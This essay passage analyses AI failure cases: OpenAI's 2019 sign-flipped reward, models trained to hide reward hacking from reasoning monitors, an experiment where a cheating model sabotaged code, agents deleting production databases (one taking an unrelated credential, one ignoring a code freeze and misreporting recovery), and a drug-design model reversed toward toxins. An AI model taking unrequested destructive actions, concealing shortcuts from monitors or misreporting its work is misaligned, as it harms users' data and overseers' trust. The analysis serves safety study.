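The formula also shows how text that was rare before training could come to make up nearly all of the output. After enough training, the model should write each continuation with a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β). The bug changes the second factor to e^(−r(x, y)/β). Suppose the original model writes explicit text once in 1,000 attempts, the reward model scores that text at −5 and everything else at 0, and β is 0.5. With the bug, the second factor is e^10, or about 22,000, for explicit text and 1 for everything else, so the model would write explicit text about 96 per cent of the time.

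The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that any rater should have been able to stop the run, as Toyota workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord, so the raters were probably reading the output while the model trained. If the reward model was still learning from the raters, their objections made the problem worse, because each one gave it more information about what they disliked.

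An automatic check could also have stopped the run. In experiments where rating continued during training, raters were already comparing the new model's text with the original's. If both were equally good, the new model would have about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 comparisons in a row. A program could have stopped training after 20 straight losses without analysing the text.

The harm was a wasted training run and some unpleasant reading for the raters.

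### Scoring a model's written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

If developers also score this reasoning during training, a model may lose points for describing a shortcut. It can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest failure earns nothing, and the model loses half a point for mentioning the shortcut. A shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, so training will favour taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

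Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, a figure that on its own would give the false impression that the model had largely stopped cheating.

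Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, 112 of them silently and 888 openly. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the signs of them, an equal batch at the end would contain 1,260 shortcuts, about 459 silent and 801 open. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The 61 per cent drop is much larger because it is based on a count of words, and a model can mention a shortcut once instead of discussing it at length as it did before.

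In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence, though from only one comparison, that the pressure made the model stop mentioning hacking. It does not show whether the pressure also caused the extra shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway as the model learned what earned points.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task where a model learned it. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit safety group Redwood Research, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks (MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues, 2025). The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but they were surprised that it also cooperated with malicious actors and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the experiment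 itself. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests, so a company that tested only conversations could have missed the problem. The researchers had taught the model about cheating on purpose, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this would happen by accident.

### The near-miss argument

The 2019 model could only write text, but the same kind of mistake could be catastrophic in a system that can act in the world and resist correction. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion prompted by OpenAI's sign error, is about whether such a mistake could lead to something worse than human extinction.

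A superintelligence that had almost been given human values could be worse than one whose goal has nothing to do with people. A superintelligence with a random goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might kill people to use their resources, but it would gain nothing from making them suffer. One with nearly human values would contain a detailed description of what people care about. If an error reversed the sign of its goal, it would use that description to bring about whatever people most want to avoid.

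OpenAI's bug was a harmless example of this. The output was so offensive because the reward model had learned quite well what the raters disliked. If it had learned nothing about their tastes, reversing its scores would have made little difference. A more capable reward model would have made the same bug worse.

One participant objected that the worst outcome has a probability close to zero because it requires nearly everything about the system to be right except for one sign. But the system's makers would be working hard to get every part right, so the parts would not be right or wrong by chance, and software that is nearly finished often has one serious bug left. The objection is stronger as a point about sign errors in particular, since most of them stop a system from learning. OpenAI's error produced fluent text only because a second sign was also flipped.

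The person who started the discussion asked whether the argument makes it harmful to work on giving AI human values at all. If one success in 30,000 turned into a reversed catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to be about 30,000 times as bad as a success is good for the work to do more harm than good. Some participants thought it could be that bad, because they considered the harm almost infinite.

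The figure of one in 30,000 is a guess. One participant first estimated about one in 3,000, then lowered it tenfold after hearing the objections. Another put the chance that even a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. That participant would have gone lower if not for caution about extremely small probabilities, and thought such a number was a poor reason to act. Others answered that the bug had already happened once at a major AI company. That is evidence that sign errors occur, but much weaker evidence about whether one would go unnoticed in a powerful system.

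### Whether people would notice in time

The training run finished while OpenAI's researchers slept, so nobody switched the system off. The main reply in the discussion, that people would switch such a system off "as OpenAI did in fact do", was wrong about what OpenAI did. But a reversed goal is very easy to notice. The researchers discovered this one as soon as they looked, and any test before release would have found it.

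Participants also argued that a system trained on the wrong goal would misbehave while it was still too weak to hide anything, because learning to deceive people takes time. They thought the danger would be greater if developers built a capable system first and gave it a goal afterwards, but considered that unlikely. OpenAI did roughly this in 2019, when it trained GPT-2 on raters' preferences after the model could already write fluent English, and developers of later language models have generally followed the same order. A model that already knows a great deal about people may have a much shorter stage of clumsy mistakes. GPT-2's bug is not evidence that this stage can disappear, because GPT-2 knew far too little to deceive anyone deliberately.

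Training can also reward the wrong behaviour when the code has no bugs, and these errors are harder to notice. In the same set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84 per cent of comparisons for the articles and 96 per cent for the posts. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences, 98 per cent of the time for news, and the raters were apparently using copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers themselves judged the human summaries better, but had failed to detect the problem while they were collecting the ratings.

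The silent shortcuts in Google's run were even harder to notice because the training had changed the text that people read to check whether a model is cheating. Tests can also be developed too late to inform a model's release. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. That test did not exist when Google released the model.

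Staged release would have contained the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file. It would also work well for a model like OpenAI's, because the fault would show in its first reply. It would work less well for a model that takes shortcuts silently, and it could fail completely if a model behaved well until it had enough access to resist being switched off.

Another proposed safeguard is to build the goal so that its opposite is relatively harmless. The developers would add a large penalty for making something useless and easy to produce, such as a certain kind of metal disc. If a bug reversed the entire goal, the system would try to make as many discs as possible. That might still be disastrous, but the system would have no reason to torment anyone. The safeguard fails if the bug reverses only the part of the goal that represents human values, as OpenAI's bug did when it reversed the raters'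 preferences and left the other term working.

### A narrow health system with a bad target

A thought experiment partly due to the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same worry to weak AI. It imagines a system that only designs medicines, but does so far better than human experts. Its makers ask it to reduce the number of deaths in a single year, 50 years from now. The error here is a badly chosen target rather than a reversed sign. If 1 per cent of people die that year, there are 80 million deaths in a population of 8 billion, but only 8 million in a population of 800 million. The system can therefore meet its target by shrinking the population beforehand.

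The system must also get its drugs past regulators. Its makers have expressed this as a requirement that patients survive and get somewhat healthier over the first few years. The system designs a drug that meets this requirement but later causes sterility or death. It also makes the drug interact with common cold and flu viruses so that the effect spreads to people who never take the drug.

Critics reply that this takes more than narrow ability. The system has to determine how many people there are, predict how a disease will spread among them and identify what counts as a death. But a drug-design program could define death as a stopped heart, and epidemiologists predict the spread of disease with statistics, without modelling anyone's thoughts. The system would still have to treat the size of the population as something it may change. A program that only compared molecules by their effects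 on a patient could not find this plan.

Another objection is that no sensible health agency would choose this target, because mortality normally means deaths divided by population, and killing people would raise it. But a rate can also reward killing. A system told to reduce deaths from heart disease could succeed by poisoning patients before heart disease killed them. A rate measured only in the fiftieth year would leave out everyone who died before then. A better target would be the chance that people alive today survive, counting deaths from any cause, although even this would not count sterility as a harm.

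The most practical objection is that people would read the plan before carrying it out. A system that knows nothing about human minds has no reason to hide its intentions and could not invent a convincing lie. But it might print only a chemical design and an estimate of "reduced mortality" instead of a plan, which could mislead people without any attempt to deceive them. They would also have to ask for the expected population and the side effects, and have some way to check the answers.

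The system counts as weak AI, but it is extraordinarily good at its one task. A less capable program with the same target would probably design a drug that failed or harmed patients during the trial. A trial would do little to protect against the drug in the thought experiment, because the harm appears years later, and by then the first patients could have spread it.

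## AI agents that deleted data in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's 2019 model could do little harm because it could only write text. An AI agent also writes text, but other software runs some of that text as commands, which lets the agent use other programs and work through a task in many steps. In 2025 and 2026, several agents deleted data that their users needed.

An AI agent can delete data by accident only if the model misjudges what to do and its permissions allow the command. Whether the data can be recovered depends on backups. After most of these accidents, the people and companies involved disagreed publicly about whether the model, the permissions or the backups were at fault.

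### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database in about nine seconds. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, wrongly describes Cursor as a Railway product.

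The most detailed account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, which works like a password for programs, so the agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identification code. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on.

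Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane had created it to add and remove custom web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. He says that every Railway token has full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had access to the whole account, the widest of several available scopes, but he admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts could be largely right, because the narrower tokens he lists mostly limit where they work, such as one project or environment, rather than which commands they allow. If the web addresses belonged to the live system, a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete the database.

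Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that a person who clicked the wrong button could undo the mistake. Requests sent directly by a program, like the agent's, took effect immediately and without confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed rules it said it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible reason for an action without any record of what caused it. One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that keeps past versions of files. That rule did not strictly cover deleting a Railway volume, but another rule prohibited guessing.

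The backups seemed to disappear too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. But Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. On Sunday its chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch, and Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that three months of data remained missing, but Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's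 announcement of the recovery. The often repeated figure of a 30-hour outage is also doubtful, because PocketOS was already running again on the old backup when Crane wrote his post, roughly 30 hours after the deletion. The recent records were missing for about two days.

The evidence supports all three causes to different degrees. Neither Crane nor Railway disputes that the model took a drastic step nobody had requested, and they agree that the token could do far more than its purpose required. A narrower token would have been the most dependable protection, since Railway would have refused the request however badly the model reasoned. Because the backups were poorly placed, the disruption lasted two days instead of about an hour, but the offsite copy kept the loss from becoming permanent.

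Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the deletion of backups, but the delay does not cover every case. In July 2026 another customer, denseflux, reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that an agent had wiped a live database. Railway's automated support account replied that it could not restore data after actions by users, including actions an agent took for them. The customer's account is the only evidence of the deletion. Possibly a program can empty a database without deleting the volume it sits on, in which case the new delay might never apply.

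### Replit and Amazon

The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded, according to his posts, which LatestLY reprinted.

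The details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He called this "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The model was wrong about both the deletion and the recovery. The second mistake might have been more harmful, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. The permissions were also too broad, since an agent doing development work could reach the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases and by building a mode in which the agent can only plan. The need for this mode suggests that Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction to the agent that nothing enforced.

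The causes are more disputed in a case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make changes without intervening, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

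Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected one service, a spending tracker for customers, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon called this false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

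Both sides therefore agree that the permissions were too broad. That explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but Amazon did not explain in its reply why Kiro chose to. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same thing, but the published accounts do not describe the original problem well enough to judge whether an engineer would have deleted a working service to repair it. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to attribute the deletion to access. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

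An agent can also contribute to an outage without any permissions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week in March 2026. Amazon said that AI tools played a part in only one of them, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting. If Amazon's account is correct, tighter limits on the agent would not have prevented that one failure, because the engineer trusted the agent's advice and carried out the mistake.

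### The 48,218 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 project files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since been deleted. The developer's account is the only evidence that the files were lost.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who was working on software that analyses past prices of stock options. He had asked an AI agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test area containing 614 folders that were links to the live files. While clearing out the old test area, the agent followed the links and deleted the files they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, when it was meant to delete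 only about 7,300. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to a cleanup script, written by the agent, that failed to recognise a type of Windows link. If so, this was an ordinary bug that human programmers also make. If the developer had given the agent permission to read the live files but not delete them, the bug would have produced a harmless error message.

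The loss was worse mainly because there were no backups. The project used git, but the agent also damaged the git history, which was on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. Other Reddit users pointed out that a copy on a remote server would have saved the work.

### Attempts to count the incidents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, including Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about their agents.

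Public collections have less of a commercial motive. The AI Incident Database has entries for PocketOS and Replit, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. But they depend on what other people publish and can repeat its mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary dated 27 April, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, although Railway had restored the data the day before. Such collections also miss incidents that companies don't disclose. The public learned of the December interruption at Amazon because employees talked to a newspaper.

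None of these counts includes the tasks that agents completed without harm. Cyera's 188 cases would mean that about one task in 5,300 went wrong if they came from a million tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. There is also no matching count of databases that people deleted by hand, so the figures can't be used to judge whether agents are more careless than the engineers they assist.

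### Whether these accidents support the weak-AI argument

These agents ran on general models, so the accidents are poor evidence about narrow systems. Crane stressed that PocketOS was using the best model on the market because he expected people to say that a better one would have prevented the accident.

The four deletions do support the first premise of the bug argument, that harm depends mainly on what people have put under a program's control. In each case the agent had access to something its task did not require. Three of the users had also given instructions that should have prevented the damage. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Crane's project had rules against guessing, and the Reddit user had asked the agent to leave the originals alone. Such instructions make a harmful command less likely, but the command still works if the agent has permission to run it. Crane likewise argued that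 the limits must be in the systems an agent connects to, "Not in a paragraph of text the model is supposed to read and obey."

It is less clear that the agents were dangerous because they were stupid. An ordinary script that met the wrong credential at PocketOS would have stopped with an error message, probably without doing any harm. Searching other files for a token and writing a valid request to Railway took considerable skill. But the agent lacked the judgement to check what the volume contained, which a more capable agent might have done.

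Newer models still make such mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary copy. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that the software had automatically switched to an older model before the error, which may have contributed. Two anecdotes are not enough to tell whether the error rate is rising or falling.

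Even a falling error rate might not reduce the harm, because people give better agents more to do. If an agent makes one destructive mistake in 10,000 tasks and a company gives it 10,000 tasks a month, it will cause about one accident a month. If the next model makes mistakes half as often per task but the company gives it 40,000 tasks a month, the number of accidents doubles. Crane told ABC News after the deletion that he would still use AI every day for everything his company does. Trust in coding agents has a better basis than the misplaced trust in narrow machines that worried Bundy, because the agents usually do the work well, and this makes it harder to persuade people not to give them more permissions.

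No agent resisted when people stepped in, so none of the four deletions was a loss of control. But the PocketOS agent obtained a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Writers who worry about superintelligence also fear that kind of behaviour, so the case is relevant to both weak AI and superintelligence.

### Agents that repair running systems

The agents at PocketOS and Amazon were both trying to fix something. Some engineers want agents to make such repairs routinely. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, proposes that agents respond first when a system fails and call a person only if they cannot solve the problem.

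Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and expects it to work in many cases, but he worries about the failures that the agents cannot handle. He starts from Ashby's law, the principle in the study of control systems that a controller must be more complex to cope with more kinds of situation. AI agents are complex enough to deal with many kinds of failure, but that complexity also makes them hard to predict. One day, he argues, agents will try to repair a complicated fault and make it worse. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Dietterich and Horvitz worried similarly about pilots who take over from an autopilot.

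Hochstein doubts that better models will solve this. He expects them to behave in more complex ways without becoming as predictable to their colleagues as people usually are. His example is an incident at OpenAI in which agents used previously unknown security holes to get around internal protections and finish their work. The incident is evidence that agents can surprise their makers, but it did not involve a failed repair. Hochstein presents his scenario as a forecast. If the Financial Times' account is right, the closest real case is the small interruption at Amazon in December.

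A rare disaster could do more harm than many successful repairs prevent, even if total downtime stays the same. If agents shorten 99 outages by an hour each and lengthen the hundredth by 99 hours, the total is unchanged, but most businesses can cope with an extra hour offline much more easily than with an extra four days. A company that wants faster repairs without this risk could let agents make only changes that people can reverse. Railway's 48-hour delay does this for deletions. This is harder for repairs such as restarting an overloaded server, because the restart could start a cascade like the one at Microsoft before anyone can undo it.

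## A drug-discovery model turned to toxic molecules

The malicious-hands argument concerns tools that do exactly what their users want, unlike the agents that deleted databases. A widely discussed example is a test that harmed nobody. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, had a program that designs molecules for new medicines and avoids toxic ones. For an arms-control conference in 2021, its scientists made the program favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

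This is also a purer case of weak AI than the earlier ones, because the company's program used machine learning to do one kind of task and did it well.

### Why the company ran the test

The conference, Spiez Convergence, takes place in Switzerland every two years. It brings scientists, companies and officials together to judge how new research might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*). Many speakers first consider what harm their own work could do when they prepare their talks.

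Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, had worked on neurotoxins and Ebola without ever considering that somebody might misuse their software, according to Evans (2022), a Harvard researcher who studies science and security. Ekins told WRAL TechWire that when he presented the results, "you could almost hear a pin drop".

### How a small change reversed the program

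One part of the program proposes molecules. Another part predicts what each molecule would do in the body and turns the predictions into a score, which guides the next round of proposals. Normally a molecule gains points for a useful biological effect and loses points for toxicity, but in the test it gained points for both.

Suppose two molecules each have a predicted effect of 6, but one has a predicted toxicity of 1 and the other of 8. The program normally subtracts toxicity from effect, so they score 5 and −2, and the safer one ranks higher. If it adds toxicity instead, they score 7 and 14, and the more toxic one ranks higher.

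A sign error at OpenAI in 2019 caused much the same reversal by accident. In both cases, the reversal worked only because the system had learned its original job well, so a drug-discovery program that makes better predictions is both more valuable to a drug company and more dangerous when reversed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review of drug-design methods, describes such programs as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise".

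The program needed very little intelligence for this. It could not read, plan or represent what a weapon is for. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it ran on a 2015 Mac. The company had already used it to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as nerve agents, and Urbina said the test "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

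The scientists chose the purpose and steered the search towards molecules resembling one particular nerve agent, although they did not give the program that agent's exact structure. It is therefore not very surprising that the program found it. But the scientists reported that the training examples included none of the nerve agents the program rediscovered, so it had not simply copied them.

### What the authors withheld and how officials responded

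Ekins, Urbina and two arms-control specialists, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, described the test in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They left out details that would help someone repeat it. Ekins says in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss government laboratory that helps to organise the conference approved the text before they submitted it, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more details.

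The scientists did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether anyone could make them. They stopped because they felt uneasy about going further, and nobody outside the company had to intervene. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins says the company will never share the list, although people have emailed to ask for it.

Officials reacted quickly. The authors briefed the White House science office in March. In June, Ekins spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. An American defence agency invited him in August, and the FBI also phoned. Most of the official interest Ekins lists consisted of invitations to speak.

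He also spoke in June at a workshop at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the international ban. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) reports that the workshop recommended ethical guidance and more training for scientists, and concluded only that greater security around the software "may be appropriate". Ekins has since asked whether the test should have happened, and now advises scientists to weigh the risks and benefits before starting such work.

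### A prediction is not a poison

*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a press statement from Lentzos's university, King's College London, says the software generated 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic", but nobody knows whether they were. The test showed how easily someone can redirect the program, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, and this finding stands even if most of the molecules are harmless.

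Ekins regards the rediscovery of known weapons as validation. It does show that the list contains some real poisons, but not what share of the other molecules would work. That share could be small. Suppose a program considers 10 million molecules, of which 1,000 are as toxic as the user wants. If it recognises all of those but wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the rest, it will list about 41,000 molecules, and only about 2 per cent of them will be what the user wanted. This happens because sufficiently toxic molecules are rare, just as most missile alarms are false because real attacks are rare.

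An attacker would need only one of the 1,000, but would have to make and test molecules to find it. The predictions were also least reliable for the new molecules, which were quite unlike those from which the program had learned to predict toxicity. Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the workshop a general warning about this weakness. He thought the danger of misuse was obvious but "should not be overblown".

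### From a design to a weapon

The authors thought the step from a design to a real substance might not be large. Software can suggest ways to make a molecule, and many companies make molecules to order with few checks on what they are making. Other chemists were more sceptical. Marwin Segler of Microsoft told the workshop that such software has trouble predicting whether a reaction will work in practice or on a larger scale. Coley added that it works much better for typical medicines than for nerve agents. Both meant the software of 2022, which Segler expected to improve with more data and automated experiments.

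Toxicity is also just one of the properties a weapon needs. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* lists stability, raw materials, manufacturing capacity and regulatory oversight among the obstacles, and argues that these also partly explain why AI has not produced miracle medicines. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) makes a similar comparison with the many promising drugs that nobody could manufacture affordably. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied that a rapid supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons programme. Both may be right, since Fertig's point applies mainly to people who already have laboratories and trained chemists.

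Legal controls help less against new substances than against known ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, however it was designed, but in practice officials look for what they already know about. Evans argues that American oversight of biological research concentrates on lists of known threats and leaves few resources for unexpected ones, such as those that arise from the use of AI in biology.

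Von Csefalvay did not think that a new nerve agent would necessarily escape detection, and expected existing antidotes to work against it. But detection also depends on governments paying for it, and Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

The critics' best argument is that attackers have little need for new agents. Chemists already know how to make the traditional ones, so designing another adds work. Brackmann and colleagues accept this point but still call the test a wake-up call. Their concession is more credible because one of them, Invernizzi, also helped to write up the test and had no obvious reason to understate its importance.

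A new design adds little for a novice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack requires a design and four further steps, and a novice has a 10 per cent chance of completing each of the four. Known agents already provide the design, so the chance of success is 0.1 to the power of 4, or one in 10,000, and a perfect design program would not change it. A tool that doubled the novice's chance at each of the four steps would raise the chance of success to one in 625, sixteen times as high.

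The calculation does not apply to a government that has the skills and wants a substance its enemies do not expect. Von Csefalvay replied that well-equipped states had long been able to search for new agents by computer but had found little. This is weak evidence, because a successful programme would probably be secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that information about how states use AI in this area is often classified.

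### Specialised tools and general models

General models might help a novice with the other steps. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a February 2025 review, distinguishes programs that design biological molecules from chatbots, which can help with planning and organisation. It warns that AI could reduce the training an attacker needs. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a February 2026 review, says that the need for equipment, regulated materials and practical skill still limits the danger from general models in chemistry, but that the models are gradually overcoming these barriers.

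The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. People learn this kind of practical skill mostly at the laboratory bench, so it had seemed hard to get from a computer. However, the study tested the model's advice, which a novice would still have to carry out.

Researchers measure the practical effect with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small, and their models soon became outdated. A more recent study found that general models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help. Participants did tasks that stood in for parts of acquiring a biological weapon, because real attempts would be dangerous and possibly illegal. The report calls for larger studies to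 confirm the result. Researchers have also paid less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones, so there is less evidence about the kind of danger the 2022 test involved.

Most evidence about specialised tools concerns what they could do and who can get them. According to one study in the report, 23 per cent of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those, or about 14 per cent of the best-performing tools, were fully open source. These figures do not show that any of the tools has helped an attacker. The tools' designs often fail, and users have to test them in a laboratory.

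But specialised tools are also weakening one of the barriers. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from June 2026, explains that biological models increasingly predict results that scientists once had to find by trial and error. This helps people who already know how to use the predictions.

Whether general or specialised AI adds more risk therefore depends on the user. General models now look more dangerous in the hands of novices, because novices lack practical skill far more than new designs, while a specialised tool could matter more to an expert team. The evidence about novices comes largely from stand-in tasks and tests of knowledge, and there is even less evidence about expert teams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not settle whether AI mainly helps novices or makes experts more efficient.

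General models working as agents can now operate specialised programs, so a user can type a request in ordinary English without learning the software. There is little research on how much this helps people without training.

### Why the safeguards differ

A general model receives requests in words, which often reveal what the user wants. Its makers can train it to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check the question and the answer. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra protections of this kind because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

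Users of the company's program set which predictions it rewarded. The program had no representation of why they wanted the result, so it could not refuse a harmful use. Removing its data on toxicity would have defeated its purpose, since drug designers need to know which molecules to avoid. Some developers of biological tools leave dangerous material out of the training data or train a model to reject certain viruses, but a survey of 375 biological tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent.

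Most of the authors' proposals therefore dealt with the software's users. They suggested waiting lists, so that a company could check who its users were, and access through an online service that keeps the program on the company's own computers. Ekins told Scientific American that such a service could limit how many molecules a user generates and return only those with low predicted toxicity. This could work for the company's own program, which it had not licensed to anyone in 2022, but von Csefalvay pointed out that it would not stop someone who built a similar program from free software. He feared that restrictions would hinder honest researchers without stopping a determined attacker. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop.

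Checks by manufacturers avoid part of this problem. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whether the design came from a specialised program, a chatbot or a textbook. A chatbot's refusals can prevent misuse of a specialised program only when people use the program through the chatbot, and anyone with a copy of an open-source design tool can run it directly.

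## Cyberattacks with cheap AI models in 2026

The drug-design test of 2021 harmed nobody, so it could only suggest what people might do with a simple tool. The closest thing so far to a real test of the malicious-hands argument came in the autumn of 2026, when criminals and state-backed groups used AI agents to break into real computer systems. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI.

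The agency thought the attacks were cheap largely because hacking frameworks were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Frameworks are software that runs an AI model as an agent. Programmers originally wrote them for security testers, who break into an organisation's systems with its permission to find security flaws before criminals do. The resellers illegally sell access to closed models, which run only on computers their makers control.

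The attackers had not exploited any new weaknesses, and the agents used ordinary security tools that a typical attacker could already get. But the NCSC also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible because the agents' advantage is in speed, thoroughness and cost.

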